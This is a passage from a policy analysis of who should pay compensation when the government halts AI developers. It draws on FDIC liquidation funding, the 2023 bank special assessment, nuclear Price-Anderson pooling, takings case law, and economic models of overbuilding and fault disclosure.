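Now suppose officials permanently ban all the hypothetical developer's models, all its creditors committed their money before the cut-off date, and a court finds that the ban had a reasonable basis.

| $bn | One developer banned | Whole industry banned |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured claims | 45 | 95 |
| Paid from the company's assets | 42 | 42 |
| Statutory payment to bondholders | 1 | 8.4 |
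| Statutory payment to cloud provider | 2 | 44.6 |
| Statutory payment to shareholders | 0 | 0 |
| Total statutory payments | 3 | 53 |

The company's trustee could still sue for the value of the models, though the claim would probably fail. If the court awarded the full $150 billion, the government would first recover the $3 billion or $53 billion it had paid creditors, because it had taken over their claims. Shareholders would receive the remaining $147 billion or $97 billion. Without that recovery, the government would pay for part of the same loss twice.

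The government would need much of the money before any court ruled. If it initially estimated the cloud provider's damages in the industry-wide case at $60 billion, it would owe creditors $33 billion within 60 days. It would owe another $20 billion, plus interest, if the valuer later put the damages at $80 billion.

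## Who pays: charging the cost to the AI industry

Under the industry-wide ban described above, the government would owe creditors $33 billion within 60 days and another $20 billion after the final valuation. AI companies could not raise that much so quickly, particularly if the ban had stopped most of them from earning anything. Under OLA, the Treasury covers a similar gap by lending the money first and recovering it later.

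### How the FDIC borrows

The money passes through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, a Treasury account that stays empty until the FDIC needs it. Once the FDIC becomes receiver, it can borrow from the Treasury if the Treasury Secretary accepts its liquidation plan. Under the U.S. Code, the interest rate is the yield on comparable government bonds plus a surcharge, which must exceed the gap between corporate and government bond yields. If government bonds paid 4 per cent and corporate bonds paid 5 per cent, the FDIC would pay more than 5 per cent.

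For the first 30 days, the FDIC can borrow up to 10 per cent of the total assets in the company's latest financial statement. After that, or earlier if the FDIC finishes its valuation, the limit becomes 90 per cent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. Before the Treasury lends under the higher limit, the two agencies must agree on a repayment schedule and show that asset sales and industry assessments will cover the debt and interest.

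Fair value may be hard to establish when markets have stopped working. The Federal Register's *Calculation of Maximum Obligation Limitation* (2012) records a comment that it might be impossible to value some assets credibly in a long crisis. The FDIC and the Treasury replied that their definition was flexible enough for this. That flexibility would help the FDIC act quickly, but it also makes the limit on its obligations less strict than it looks.

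An AI compensation scheme could not simply copy this limit. The hypothetical solvent developer had $52 billion of assets left after a ban, so the FDIC could borrow at most $46.8 billion, less than the $53 billion creditors would be owed in an industry-wide ban. Even $46.8 billion is too high, because creditors would already have received the assets meant to repay the loan. The OLA limit suits a company that is short of cash but still has valuable assets to sell. Compensation for a ban mostly replaces value that no longer exists, so nearly all the repayment would have to come from someone other than the developer.

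### Who repays the Treasury

The FDIC first uses the proceeds from selling the failed company's assets. It can also recover up to two years' pay from executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure, or more if they committed fraud.

If the FDIC still owes money, it must charge creditors who received more than they were entitled to from the liquidation proceeds alone, and recover the entire difference, except for payments that kept essential operations going. In the earlier example with two creditors, A would therefore keep the extra 30 it received for its computer service, and large financial companies would cover any resulting shortfall. If the FDIC had paid A the extra 30 for another reason, it would have to charge A that amount before charging those companies.

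A scheme that paid creditors of a halted AI developer more than their liquidation value would have to omit this step, because otherwise the government would pay compensation and then take it back.

The last source of money is an assessment on financial companies with at least $50 billion in assets, and on any other nonbank company that the Federal Reserve supervises. Larger and riskier companies pay a higher rate. The FDIC must set the rates using a "risk matrix" that considers, among other things:

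- how much the company borrows and how dependable its funding is
- what it already pays towards other rescue schemes, such as deposit insurance
- how far it benefited from the liquidation
- whether risks it created in the previous ten years contributed to the failure.

The matrix must also let charges rise when the economy is strong and fall when it is weak. The FDIC normally has to collect enough to repay each Treasury loan within 60 months, but the Treasury Secretary can approve an extension to avoid serious harm to the financial system.

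### The criticism that the fund starts empty

The banking-law scholar Arthur Wilmarth argues that this arrangement discourages officials from using OLA. Large banks lobbied successfully against paying premiums in advance, so the FDIC would have to borrow from the Treasury during a crisis. That would increase the federal debt and suggest to voters that they might have to pay. Wilmarth thinks this is probably why regulators did not use OLA for Silicon Valley Bank's parent company in March 2023, during a political fight over the debt ceiling.

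He also thinks the choice was expensive. Under OLA, the FDIC could have sold the parent's securities and venture capital businesses, and the parent could not have claimed $1.9 billion it had on deposit at the bank. Large financial companies would have repaid all the FDIC's losses, but the FDIC in fact charged some smaller banks too.

The debt ceiling explanation is an inference, and regulators may have found it faster to use the bank rules they knew. One of the costs has also become less certain. *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge rejected the parent's claim to the deposit, by then $1.71 billion, because the parent's own executives had caused the bank's losses.

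The U.S. Treasury gave the main reply in 2018. It described the fund as a source of temporary cash and thought there was already little risk that a bridge company could not repay its loans. To lower that risk further, it proposed guaranteeing private loans where possible, charging a high price for public ones, and lending only against good collateral. If a loan still went unpaid, Treasury said, the FDIC should charge the industry well before the five-year deadline. Collecting money in advance also met political opposition. The Senate's 2010 bill originally included a $50 billion fund, but its sponsors dropped it after Republicans called it a bailout fund.

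A banned AI developer would have little to offer as collateral, so the Treasury's reply would not help there. Wilmarth's worry about political reluctance would still apply.

### The charge after the 2023 bank failures

The government has never imposed an OLA assessment, but it recently finished collecting a similar charge. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, the government protected all their depositors, including those with more money than deposit insurance covers. The Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay regular premiums into, initially covered the cost. The law required the FDIC to impose a special assessment to recover the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors.

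The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) explains how this worked. The FDIC based each bank's charge on its uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. Because that date came before the failures, no bank could reduce its share by moving deposits. The charge initially covered 114 banking organisations, out of more than 4,000 insured banks. They paid in eight quarterly instalments, seven at 3.36 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the last at 2.97. A bank with $105 billion in uninsured deposits therefore paid about $265 million over two years.

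In March 2024 the FDIC expected to recover $19.2 billion, but by September 2025 it had lowered the estimate to $16.7 billion. It had collected $14.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report*, and reduced the final instalment in March 2026 to avoid collecting too much.

The estimate of $16.7 billion assumed that the FDIC would lose the case over the parent's deposit. If the August ruling becomes final and nothing else changes, the banks will have overpaid by about a tenth. The FDIC will deduct the excess from their regular premiums, which would save the bank in the example about $27 million. The FDIC will adjust the charge once more when it closes the two receiverships, and if losses turn out higher, it can demand a further payment on 45 days' notice. It is also suing 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank, and any money it wins would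 presumably reduce the charge.

An AI levy could use the same method of charging on an estimate and correcting it later. The rate charged to banks is a less useful guide for an AI levy, because banks could easily afford a total of about a quarter of one per cent of their uninsured deposits and nearly all of them stayed open.

### What reactor owners pay after an accident

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 applies to a few companies, the owners of nuclear power plants, whose accidents could cost more than any one of them could pay. Owners pay annual premiums for $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner has to contribute, whoever caused it.

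Owners pay at most $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, and no more than $24,714,000 of that in any one year. The NRC (2023) set these limits in its latest inflation adjustment. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, whose owners could together provide $15.0 billion. The private insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion, and a surcharge of up to 5 per cent could raise it to about $16.3 billion.

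At the annual limit, the owners together would pay about $2.3 billion a year and take about six and a half years to pay their full share. The limit protects owners from a sudden burden but could delay payments to the public (Morgan Lewis, *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments*, 2023). If damage looks likely to exceed the money available, a court decides who gets paid first, and Congress must consider whether to provide more.

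A reactor's owner may still have to contribute after the reactor closes. Unit 1 at San Onofre in California no longer operates but is still one of the 95 reactors in the pool, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*.

| | OLA assessment | 2023 bank charge | Price-Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Large financial companies | 114 banking organisations at first | Owners of 95 reactors |
| Basis | Size and risk | Uninsured deposits before the failures | Same maximum for each reactor |
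| Money available in advance | None | Deposit Insurance Fund | $500 million of insurance per site |
| Time to pay | Normally up to 5 years | 2 years | About 6.5 years at the annual limit |
| Maximum | None stated | The actual loss | $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% |

Price-Anderson compensates the public for accidents, not a power company's lenders, so it is a better model for collecting money than for deciding who should receive it. It also assumes that most reactors would keep running after an accident, but in Japan every reactor was offline by May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima accident. The other nuclear utilities still had to contribute to compensation, but they had other power stations and could pass the cost on to electricity customers. An AI developer whose only product was illegal would have no other business to draw on and no customers to charge.

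### When the payers are halted too

Suppose an AI compensation scheme has a shortfall of $30 billion, which the government wants to recover over five years. Leaving aside interest, the yearly rate is:

Rate = shortfall ÷ (years × annual revenue of firms still operating)

If firms with a combined annual revenue of $200 billion share the cost, each pays 3 per cent of its revenue a year. If the halt also stops firms that earn $135 billion of that revenue, the rest each pay 9.2 per cent.

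| Revenue of these firms that the halt stops ($bn) | Revenue left to charge ($bn) | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3% |
| 135 | 65 | 9.2% |
| 180 | 20 | 30% |
| 200 | 0 | Nobody left to pay |

A charge of 9.2 per cent of revenue could exceed a company's profit. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have had to pay any such charge from savings. If the charge drove out a firm with $20 billion in revenue, the rate for the others would rise to 13.3 per cent, and the departing firm's creditors might ask for compensation too.

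The size of the shortfall also depends on how many firms the halt covers. A levy to recover the $3 billion owed to creditors in the single-company ban would cost firms earning $200 billion 0.3 per cent of their revenue a year. To recover the $53 billion owed in the industry-wide ban, firms earning $65 billion would have to pay 16.3 per cent. The levy therefore works well for a halt at one company, which the government could afford to pay for anyway, but badly for an industry-wide halt, which is much more expensive and is the one Congress would most want the industry to fund.

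Spreading the recovery over more years would lower the yearly charge. With interest at 5 per cent, recovering $30 billion from a $65 billion revenue base would take 10.7 per cent of revenue a year over five years, or 3.7 per cent over 20 years. The longer period would leave the Treasury depending on companies that might not exist by the end of it. Congress could instead set a maximum rate, as Price-Anderson does, and have taxpayers cover the rest. A 3 per cent limit would raise about $10 billion from the remaining firms over five years and leave taxpayers to cover $20 billion.

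There is a good argument for making the public pay at least some of this cost. If officials halted dangerous models to protect everyone, people far beyond the AI industry would benefit. A developer that had tested its own models carefully might fairly object to paying more for that protection than a bank or a supermarket.

### Revenue, computing or risk

A firm's share of the cost can differ several-fold depending on the basis used to divide it. Suppose three firms remain and must together pay $6 billion a year. X sells older models to many customers, Y trains large models but has few sales, and Z is small and has a poor safety record. In this example, the risk basis multiplies Z's revenue by three.

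| Firm | Revenue ($bn) | Share of training compute | Charge by revenue ($bn) | Charge by compute ($bn) | Charge by risk ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 20% | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Y | 15 | 60% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Z | 10 | 20% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Revenue is the easiest basis to audit and the best guide to what a firm can afford. But a company that trained a very dangerous model and kept it for internal use would pay nothing on it. Google and Microsoft also include AI in products such as search advertising and office subscriptions, and they could argue for years about how much of that income counts as AI revenue.

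Training compute reflects more closely what a regulator is worried about, and the FRONTIER Act would use it to decide which models to cover. But it is less closely related to ability to pay, and in the example Y would owe 24 per cent of its revenue. Compute also becomes a worse measure of danger as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. If the government had banned training, a charge on current training compute would raise nothing, so officials would have to use records from before the halt.

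Basing the charge on measured risk is fairest in principle, because the companies most likely to cause a halt would pay the most. However, while the FDIC can examine a bank's debts and funding, there is no agreed scale for the danger of an AI model. If a company's own safety tests could raise its charge, it would also have a reason to run fewer of them or understate the results. Independent test results and confirmed incidents would be harder to manipulate, though a charge based on incidents could still discourage companies from reporting them.

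The levy should probably be based mainly on revenue, with a surcharge for companies that regulators or courts have found to be unsafe. A minimum charge for any firm that trains models above a compute threshold would ensure that developers with little revenue also pay.

### Collecting money before a halt

A levy collected in advance avoids the worst problem in the invented case, because firms pay their share while they still have income, before a halt stops them. The developer whose model causes the halt also pays, whereas under a later charge it usually contributes nothing beyond its remaining assets.

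A levy of 1 per cent on $200 billion of revenue would raise $2 billion in its first year. If revenue stayed the same, a $30 billion fund would take 15 years to build. If revenue doubled every year, it would take four. The fund would offer little protection if a halt came soon, and its proper size would be a guess. Congress might also be tempted to spend the money on something else, and investors might treat a visible fund as a promise that they would be paid.

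A smaller fund combined with a later charge would have each of these problems to a lesser degree. If the industry had saved $10 billion before the halt, surviving firms would have to pay the remaining $20 billion, which is 6.2 per cent of a $65 billion revenue base each year for five years, before interest. The government should keep the savings in Treasury bonds, as the FDIC would with money in the Orderly Liquidation Fund, because shares in AI companies would lose their value exactly when the fund needed to sell them.

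### Rivals, chip makers and cloud providers

If the government halts one developer, its customers will probably move to competitors. OLA's risk matrix already factors in how much a company benefited from a liquidation, so Congress would have a precedent for charging those competitors more.

A charge on current revenue does some of this automatically. Suppose customers of the halted firms move $20 billion of yearly spending to the firms still operating. The revenue base grows from $65 billion to $85 billion, the general rate falls from 9.2 to 7.1 per cent, and the firms that gained the most customers pay most of the difference. A special charge on the gains would collect more from these firms. If the extra sales earned a 25 per cent profit, a charge of half that profit would raise $2.5 billion a year, over 40 per cent of the required $6 billion.

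It would be hard to prove that a customer moved because of the halt and not because a rival had released a better model. Some rivals would gain customers because they had spent more on safety, and it seems perverse to charge them for those gains. Basing the charge on current revenue would be simpler and is probably good enough. In an industry-wide halt, foreign developers might gain the most, and Congress could charge them only on their American sales.

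Charging chip makers and cloud providers as well would greatly widen the base. They earn money from the growth of frontier AI, and many have other businesses that would survive a halt. If suppliers with $300 billion in AI sales joined the remaining developers in the invented case, the rate would fall from 9.2 per cent to 1.6 per cent. But an industry-wide halt would also reduce suppliers' AI sales. If those fell to $100 billion, the rate would be 3.6 per cent.

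Many suppliers would also receive compensation. In the industry-wide ban, the cloud provider was due $44.6 billion of the $53 billion payable to creditors. If the government charged it a fifth of the total, or $10.6 billion, the provider would keep $34 billion. Congress could get the same result with less paperwork by paying the provider only $34 billion.

It would be better to involve suppliers through a small charge on their sales to frontier developers before any halt, so that they contribute while business is good. Congress would have to avoid charging the same money twice, since a developer usually pays its cloud provider from revenue that the levy has already counted. It would need to take particular care with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop models and rent out the computers that run them.

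### Whether a backward-looking charge is constitutional

A company that had to pay for another company's halt might argue that the charge was unconstitutional, especially if Congress imposed it after the halt. Its best precedent would be *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). In 1992, Congress made former coal companies pay for retired miners' health care. Eastern had given up mining coal in the 1960s, before the industry agreements that Congress regarded as promises of lifetime benefits.

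The Supreme Court ruled for Eastern by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about the reason. Four justices considered the charge a taking, because it was severe, reached far into the past, and fell on a company that could not have expected it. Justice Kennedy, the fifth vote, thought the charge violated due process. He agreed with the four dissenters that a duty to pay money takes no particular piece of property, so five justices rejected the takings argument. Lower courts have mostly followed those five, which makes claims like Eastern's hard to win.

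The government would rely on *Branch v. United States* (1995). After the Bank of New England failed in 1991, the FDIC charged a solvent bank in the same group, Maine National, for the loss. Maine National could not pay, and regulators closed it. Lawyers generally read the Federal Circuit's decision as holding that this was not a taking, because Congress can make banks under common ownership share the cost when one of them fails. That reasoning would suit a charge on a halted developer's parent or subsidiary. It would suit a charge on OpenAI for a halt at Anthropic much less well, since the two are competitors with different owners.

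A later case helps the government more. In *Commonwealth Edison v. United States* (2001), the Federal Circuit upheld a charge on electricity companies for cleaning up the federal plants that had enriched uranium for their reactors, even though Congress had imposed it years after many of the purchases. The companies had no common owner, but each had used the plants and paid in proportion to its use. An AI developer could argue that it had never benefited from a rival's model in that way.

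The levy's legal risk would probably depend mainly on its timing and basis. A charge on what companies earn after the law passes would be close to an ordinary tax and therefore relatively safe. A charge based on training done before the law would be easier to challenge, particularly if it was large enough to threaten a company's survival. A charge on a firm that had left the industry before Congress acted, as Eastern had, would be the most vulnerable.

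Congress could avoid most of this risk by passing the levy before any halt and charging only later revenue. Companies would then know the terms before deciding whether to stay in the business. But a developer that trained dangerous models and closed before the law took effect would pay nothing.

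## How compensation changes investment and the decision to halt

Long before any halt, a promise of compensation affects what investors decide to build. Economists have mostly studied this effect using land that the government might take for a road. Their main finding is that owners who expect full payment build too much, which complicates the design of a guarantee.

### Why a refund leads to overbuilding

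Suppose a data centre costs 100. It returns 150 without a halt and nothing with one, and the chance of a halt is 40 per cent. The expected return is 0.6 × 150 = 90, which is less than the cost, so the data centre isn't worth building. If the government refunds the cost after a halt, the owner expects 90 + 0.4 × 100 = 130 and builds. On average the owner gains 30 and the public pays 40, so the country is 10 worse off.

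The refund also removes the owner's reason to care how likely a halt is. An owner without the refund builds only if the chance of a halt is below one in three, but the refund makes the project look profitable at any chance short of certainty. Even at 90 per cent, the owner would expect to receive 105.

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, found that if the government's decision to compulsorily purchase land doesn't depend on how owners use it, paying no compensation is efficient and paying full compensation is not. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument to court decisions, tax reform and deregulation. He saw the risk of a new law as much like other business risks, which governments normally leave to the market.

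Kaplow (2003) argues in *Transition Policy* that people build too much on flood plains when they expect government relief to cover their losses. Similarly, the prospect of a ban without compensation discourages investment in products that may turn out to be harmful, most strongly where harm is most likely. Kaplow considers this effect desirable.

An owner who can't bear the risk could buy insurance, which doesn't cause the same problem because the owner pays for it. A fair premium for 100 of cover would be 40, so the owner would spend 140 to receive 130 on average, and would still not build. Kaplow adds that many regulations fall mainly on large companies, whose shareholders can spread the risk across other investments.

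But the insurance may not exist. Masur and Nash concluded in 2010 that private insurers cannot price the risk of legal change and that any relief must therefore come from government. A government could still charge for that relief. If the owner had to pay 40 in advance for the promised refund, building would again lose 10. A levy on the whole industry's revenue would not have this effect, because building one more data centre would hardly change what its owner paid.

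The result also depends on who makes the decision. In *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, Miceli (2007) found that compensation did not affect investment in a model where landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires. Investors in an AI developer would have no such control over a halt.

Owners might have some influence over the decision, however. Blume and colleagues found that when owners' choices can affect the government's decision, neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient. Shapiro (2002) points out in *Taking the Castle* that uncompensated owners may lobby, sue, or build more to make their land too expensive to take. If officials were more reluctant to halt a larger data centre, so that the chance of a halt fell from 40 to 30 per cent, and the extra size changed nothing else, the expected return in the example would rise to 105 and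 the owner would build even without a promise of compensation.

### Fairness to the people who lose

Shapiro co-wrote the 1984 paper, but he does not recommend paying nothing. He thinks voters would not tolerate it, because a few owners would bear the cost of something that benefits everyone. He draws on the legal scholar Frank Michelman, who argued in 1967 that uncompensated losses have "demoralization costs". Shapiro takes these to include other people's sympathy for the losers and fear of suffering the same loss.

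Lawyers usually summarise Michelman's test as a comparison between demoralization costs and settlement costs, which are the costs of identifying and paying the losers. Suppose leaving a halted developer's suppliers unpaid would make other companies withdraw investment, a demoralization cost of 15 to the economy, while running a compensation scheme would cost 5. Under the test, the government should pay compensation, but not if the scheme would cost 20. The test is difficult to apply because nobody has a reliable way to measure demoralization costs.

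Shapiro also describes a San Francisco property developer called Haas, who paid about $1.6 million for land after the city approved an apartment building. The city then restricted building heights, the land lost much of its value, and a court awarded him nothing. Shapiro asks whether the price Haas paid was already discounted for this risk, as the price of an AI developer's shares may be for the risk of a halt.

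That reply works better for a lender who negotiated a higher interest rate than for a small supplier who never thought about a halt. It also assumes that halts are justified. If officials often stopped harmless models, fear of a halt would discourage useful work. Kaplow answers that capital that will soon be worthless is better left unbuilt, even if the ban is a mistake. In the example, a mistaken halt destroys the same 150 as a justified one. The better remedy is to prevent mistaken halts, although that does not help people who have already lost money from one.

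### How the bill affects officials

Another argument for compensation is that officials who don't have to pay it will order halts too readily, an effect economists call fiscal illusion. Suppose a halt would prevent 50 units of expected harm but cost investors 80. An official who considered only the harm prevented would issue the order, but might not if the government had to pay investors the 80. Blume and colleagues accepted that this effect could justify some compensation.

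Kaplow objects that officials don't receive the benefits of their decisions either. If the figures were reversed, so that a halt prevented 80 of harm and cost investors 50, a department that had to pay the 50 would get nothing back for the 80. He warns that charging the government for every cost and crediting it with no benefit could produce decisions "heavily skewed toward inactivity". The danger is greater with AI because nobody sees the disaster that a successful halt prevents.

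Governments also respond to costs differently from firms. Damages reduce a company's profit, but a cabinet secretary loses no personal income when the Treasury pays a claim. The secretary cares about the payment mainly because it can affect votes, reputation and the department's budget. The Judgment Fund pays court awards for takings, often years after the order, so these awards would put little pressure on the official who signed it. A statutory payment due within 60 days would attract more attention.

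Compensation could make halts more frequent by reducing lenders' opposition. Lenders facing heavy losses have strong reasons to lobby against a halt, while each member of the public gains only a little safety from one. In *Climate Policy Shouldn't Ignore Asset Stranding*, von Dulong, Gard-Murray and colleagues note that the owners of threatened fossil-fuel assets resist and obstruct strict climate policy. Paying those owners could likewise reduce their opposition.

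There is little evidence on whether having to pay compensation discourages governments from acting. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, which found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. This suggests that it does. The study is weak evidence about emergencies, though, because officials can usually build a road somewhere else or a year later.

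A large bill could also delay an urgent halt. Officials might wait for more evidence before ordering the industry-wide halt that cost $53 billion in the earlier example, or stop only one company when the danger came from several. If they had to pay for taking control of a developer but not for banning its models, they might choose a ban even where having a receiver run the developer would be safer.

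Issuing a short provisional order too readily is probably less harmful than issuing one too reluctantly, since officials can lift the order within weeks. The case for requiring the government to consider investors' losses is stronger when it renews an order or makes it permanent. Congress could appropriate money in advance for the first payments and require a published estimate of the cost before each renewal.

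The law review essay *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation* argues that compensation may also limit corruption. If a halt cost the government nothing, an official could threaten one to extract favours, or a company could seek one against a rival. Compensation would make a halt more expensive and more visible, though an official could still threaten one.

### What German share prices suggest

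The overbuilding argument assumes that investors believe what the government says about compensation. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2019) tested what investors expected when Germany tried to generate less electricity from lignite, a heavily polluting coal.

In March 2015, the economy ministry proposed a levy on carbon dioxide emissions above a set limit from power plants more than 20 years old. The study's model predicted that this would reduce the profits of RWE, the most exposed of the listed companies, by 18 per cent. In July, after protests from industry and unions, the governing coalition chose instead to pay companies about €1.6 billion to keep some lignite plants in reserve and then close them. In August, the press reported that parliament's research service thought these payments might break EU rules on state aid. In September,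 the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure.

Sen and von Schickfus used 90 trading days of earlier prices to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the German market. They then compared the predicted and actual returns over five days centred on each announcement. The average differences were:

| News in 2015 | Announcements | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|---|
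| Levy without compensation | 3 | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Paid reserve | 4 | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Legal challenge to the payments | 3 | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the last row were statistically significant. Sen and von Schickfus conclude that investors had expected compensation from the start. If investors had ignored the risk to lignite plants, the legal challenge should not have mattered to them. If they had expected to bear the loss themselves, the offer of payment should have raised RWE's share price.

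They also checked whether the levy had surprised anyone. Trading in German electricity futures jumped on the day of the first news and stayed high for several days. Traders had therefore noticed that generating capacity might disappear, yet the shares barely moved.

The size of the later fall is less certain. RWE lost 13.5 per cent around the August news, but it had published disappointing earnings the day before. Correcting for those earnings makes the fall much smaller and only just significant. E.ON did not react in August. The result therefore depends mainly on September, when RWE fell 15 per cent and E.ON 22 per cent.

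E.ON's share price fell further than RWE's, even though old lignite plants made up only 8 per cent of its generating capacity, compared with 31 per cent of RWE's. Nuclear power may explain this, because E.ON relied more on it and the press reported that same week that energy companies had set aside too little for closing nuclear plants. Sen and von Schickfus tested this explanation by comparing both companies with EnBW, which had nuclear plants but no lignite plants that the proposals would affect. The results hardly changed. However, public bodies own almost all of EnBW's shares and few are traded, so its share price may be slow to reflect bad news.

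The study's discussion gives a fall of more than 20 per cent as its most conservative estimate, and RWE's loss as about €2 billion. That percentage matches E.ON's fall in September but not RWE's. Investors may also have ignored the levy because they expected its opponents to defeat it, regardless of compensation. The study is reasonable evidence that some investors counted on compensation, but weak evidence of how much they thought it was worth.

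Even a modest expectation of compensation could affect what companies build. If the owner in the data centre example thinks there is a chance q of a full refund after a halt, the expected return is 90 + 40q. The owner builds once q exceeds one in four. Congress could therefore cause overbuilding without promising anything, if investors think it will give in later. Germany eventually paid its nuclear operators. Sen and von Schickfus describe expectations of compensation as almost self-fulfilling, because a government may pay to avoid the shock of disappointing investors. They recommend that governments commit early and credibly to a policy, including whether they will compensate investors.

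### Paying less, or paying fewer people

Congress could try to reduce overbuilding by limiting compensation. The table applies several limits to the same data centre, which costs 100. "Investors" means the owner and any lenders together.

| Rule after a halt | Investors expect | Built? | Expected public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 90 | No | 0 |
| Half the cost | 110 | Yes | 20 |
| Full cost | 130 | Yes | 40 |
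| Market value without a halt | 150 | Yes | 60 |
| Lenders' 70 only | 118 | Yes | 28 |
| Full cost, but only if begun before the cut-off | 90 after that date | No | 0 after that date |

Paying the sunk cost instead of market value saves the public 20 on average, and under either rule the owner builds whenever the project would be profitable without a halt. But if demand had already fallen so far that the data centre was worth only 30, a refund of the sunk cost would leave the owner better off with a halt than without one. The payment should therefore be the lower of cost and market value.

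A cut-off date works better because it removes the refund for new projects while protecting people who have already invested. If Congress announces the date in advance, however, owners can rush to start projects before it. Suppose an owner could start before the deadline by spending 110 instead of 100. With a full refund, the expected return would be 134, so starting early would be worthwhile. Congress could avoid this by having the cut-off take effect on the day it is announced.

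Protecting old investments can encourage risky new ones if investors expect to be protected again. Kaplow (1989) found in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* that compensation, phase-ins and exemptions for existing investments all shield people from some effects of their choices. If Congress protected everything built before an AI halt, investors might expect the same treatment for the next dangerous technology and build more of it before the government stepped in.

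Compensating lenders but not shareholders can still lead shareholders to fund a project they would otherwise reject, because protected lenders demand less in return. Suppose lenders provide 70 of the cost and shareholders 30, and the project pays 150 if it is not halted. Ignoring ordinary interest, unprotected lenders would demand about 117 if no halt came, to make up for the 40 per cent chance of getting nothing. That would leave shareholders about 33, worth 20 on average, so they would not invest 30. If the government guarantees the 70, lenders need only 70 back. Shareholders then keep 80 if no halt comes, worth 48 on average, so they invest.

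The government pays the shareholders nothing, but they still benefit because the guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. In this example, the project goes ahead once guaranteed debt exceeds 25, and the shareholders' expected gain rises as they borrow more. The earlier rule for AI halts would pay creditors in full, so it needs its cut-off date to prevent this. If Congress also wanted to protect lenders after that date, it should cover only a small share of their loans or charge them for the guarantee.

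### Misconduct and the decision to report danger

The risk of a halt may depend partly on the developer's behaviour. Suppose three-quarters of the 40 per cent risk comes from a fault that the developer could prevent by spending another 20 on safety. The careful version of the project then costs 120 and faces only a 10 per cent chance of a halt. Without compensation, it returns 135 on average, for an expected profit of 15, so the developer builds the careful version.

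With a full refund after any halt, the careful version makes an expected profit of 27 and the careless version makes 30, so the developer chooses the careless one. If Congress refuses to pay for halts caused by the developer's carelessness, the careless version only breaks even, and the developer again chooses to be careful.

Kaplow compares this kind of condition with accident law, where victims may lose damages if their own negligence contributed to the harm. He warns that judging whether someone behaved reasonably is expensive and prone to error. That would be a serious problem for frontier AI, where experts often disagree about which precautions are adequate. A rule limited to deliberate breaches and concealment would be easier to apply, though it would leave some carelessness unpunished.

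The exclusion also affects what a developer does when it discovers a fault before officials do. Suppose reporting the fault would certainly lead to a halt, while hiding it would give officials an even chance of finding out. If the developer receives nothing when caught, hiding the fault has an expected value of 75, half of the 150 return. Under a rule that refuses payment for any misconduct, a developer whose carelessness caused the fault gets nothing for reporting it, so it would do better to hide it.

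A refund for everyone doesn't solve this. Reporting the fault would bring 100, but hiding it would be worth 125, because the developer would still receive the refund if officials found out. The payment has to depend on disclosure. If a careless developer received 80 for reporting promptly and no compensation if it hid the fault, it would report. Carelessness would then bring an expected profit of 24, compared with 27 for being careful, so the developer would still have a reason to prevent the fault. In this example, any payment between 75 and 90 would encourage the developer both to take care and to report faults.

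That range disappears if officials are bad at finding faults. If they had a one-in-four chance of discovering the fault, hiding it would be worth 112.5, more than a refund of the whole investment. Congress would then have to add a penalty for concealment, which would need to exceed 130 if the payment for reporting stayed at 80. A company that had just lost its business might be unable to pay that much. Regular inspections and protection for employees who report danger would discourage concealment without depending on the company's remaining money.

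The earlier rule for AI halts would not give shareholders this reason to report. Shareholders control the company through its board, but the rule would usually pay them nothing after a justified halt, so the threat of losing compensation because of misconduct would hardly affect them. Paying shareholders a modest amount when a developer promptly reports its own serious fault would cost the public money and reward some careless people. It could still be worth paying if it led a company to tell officials about a dangerous model before anyone was hurt.
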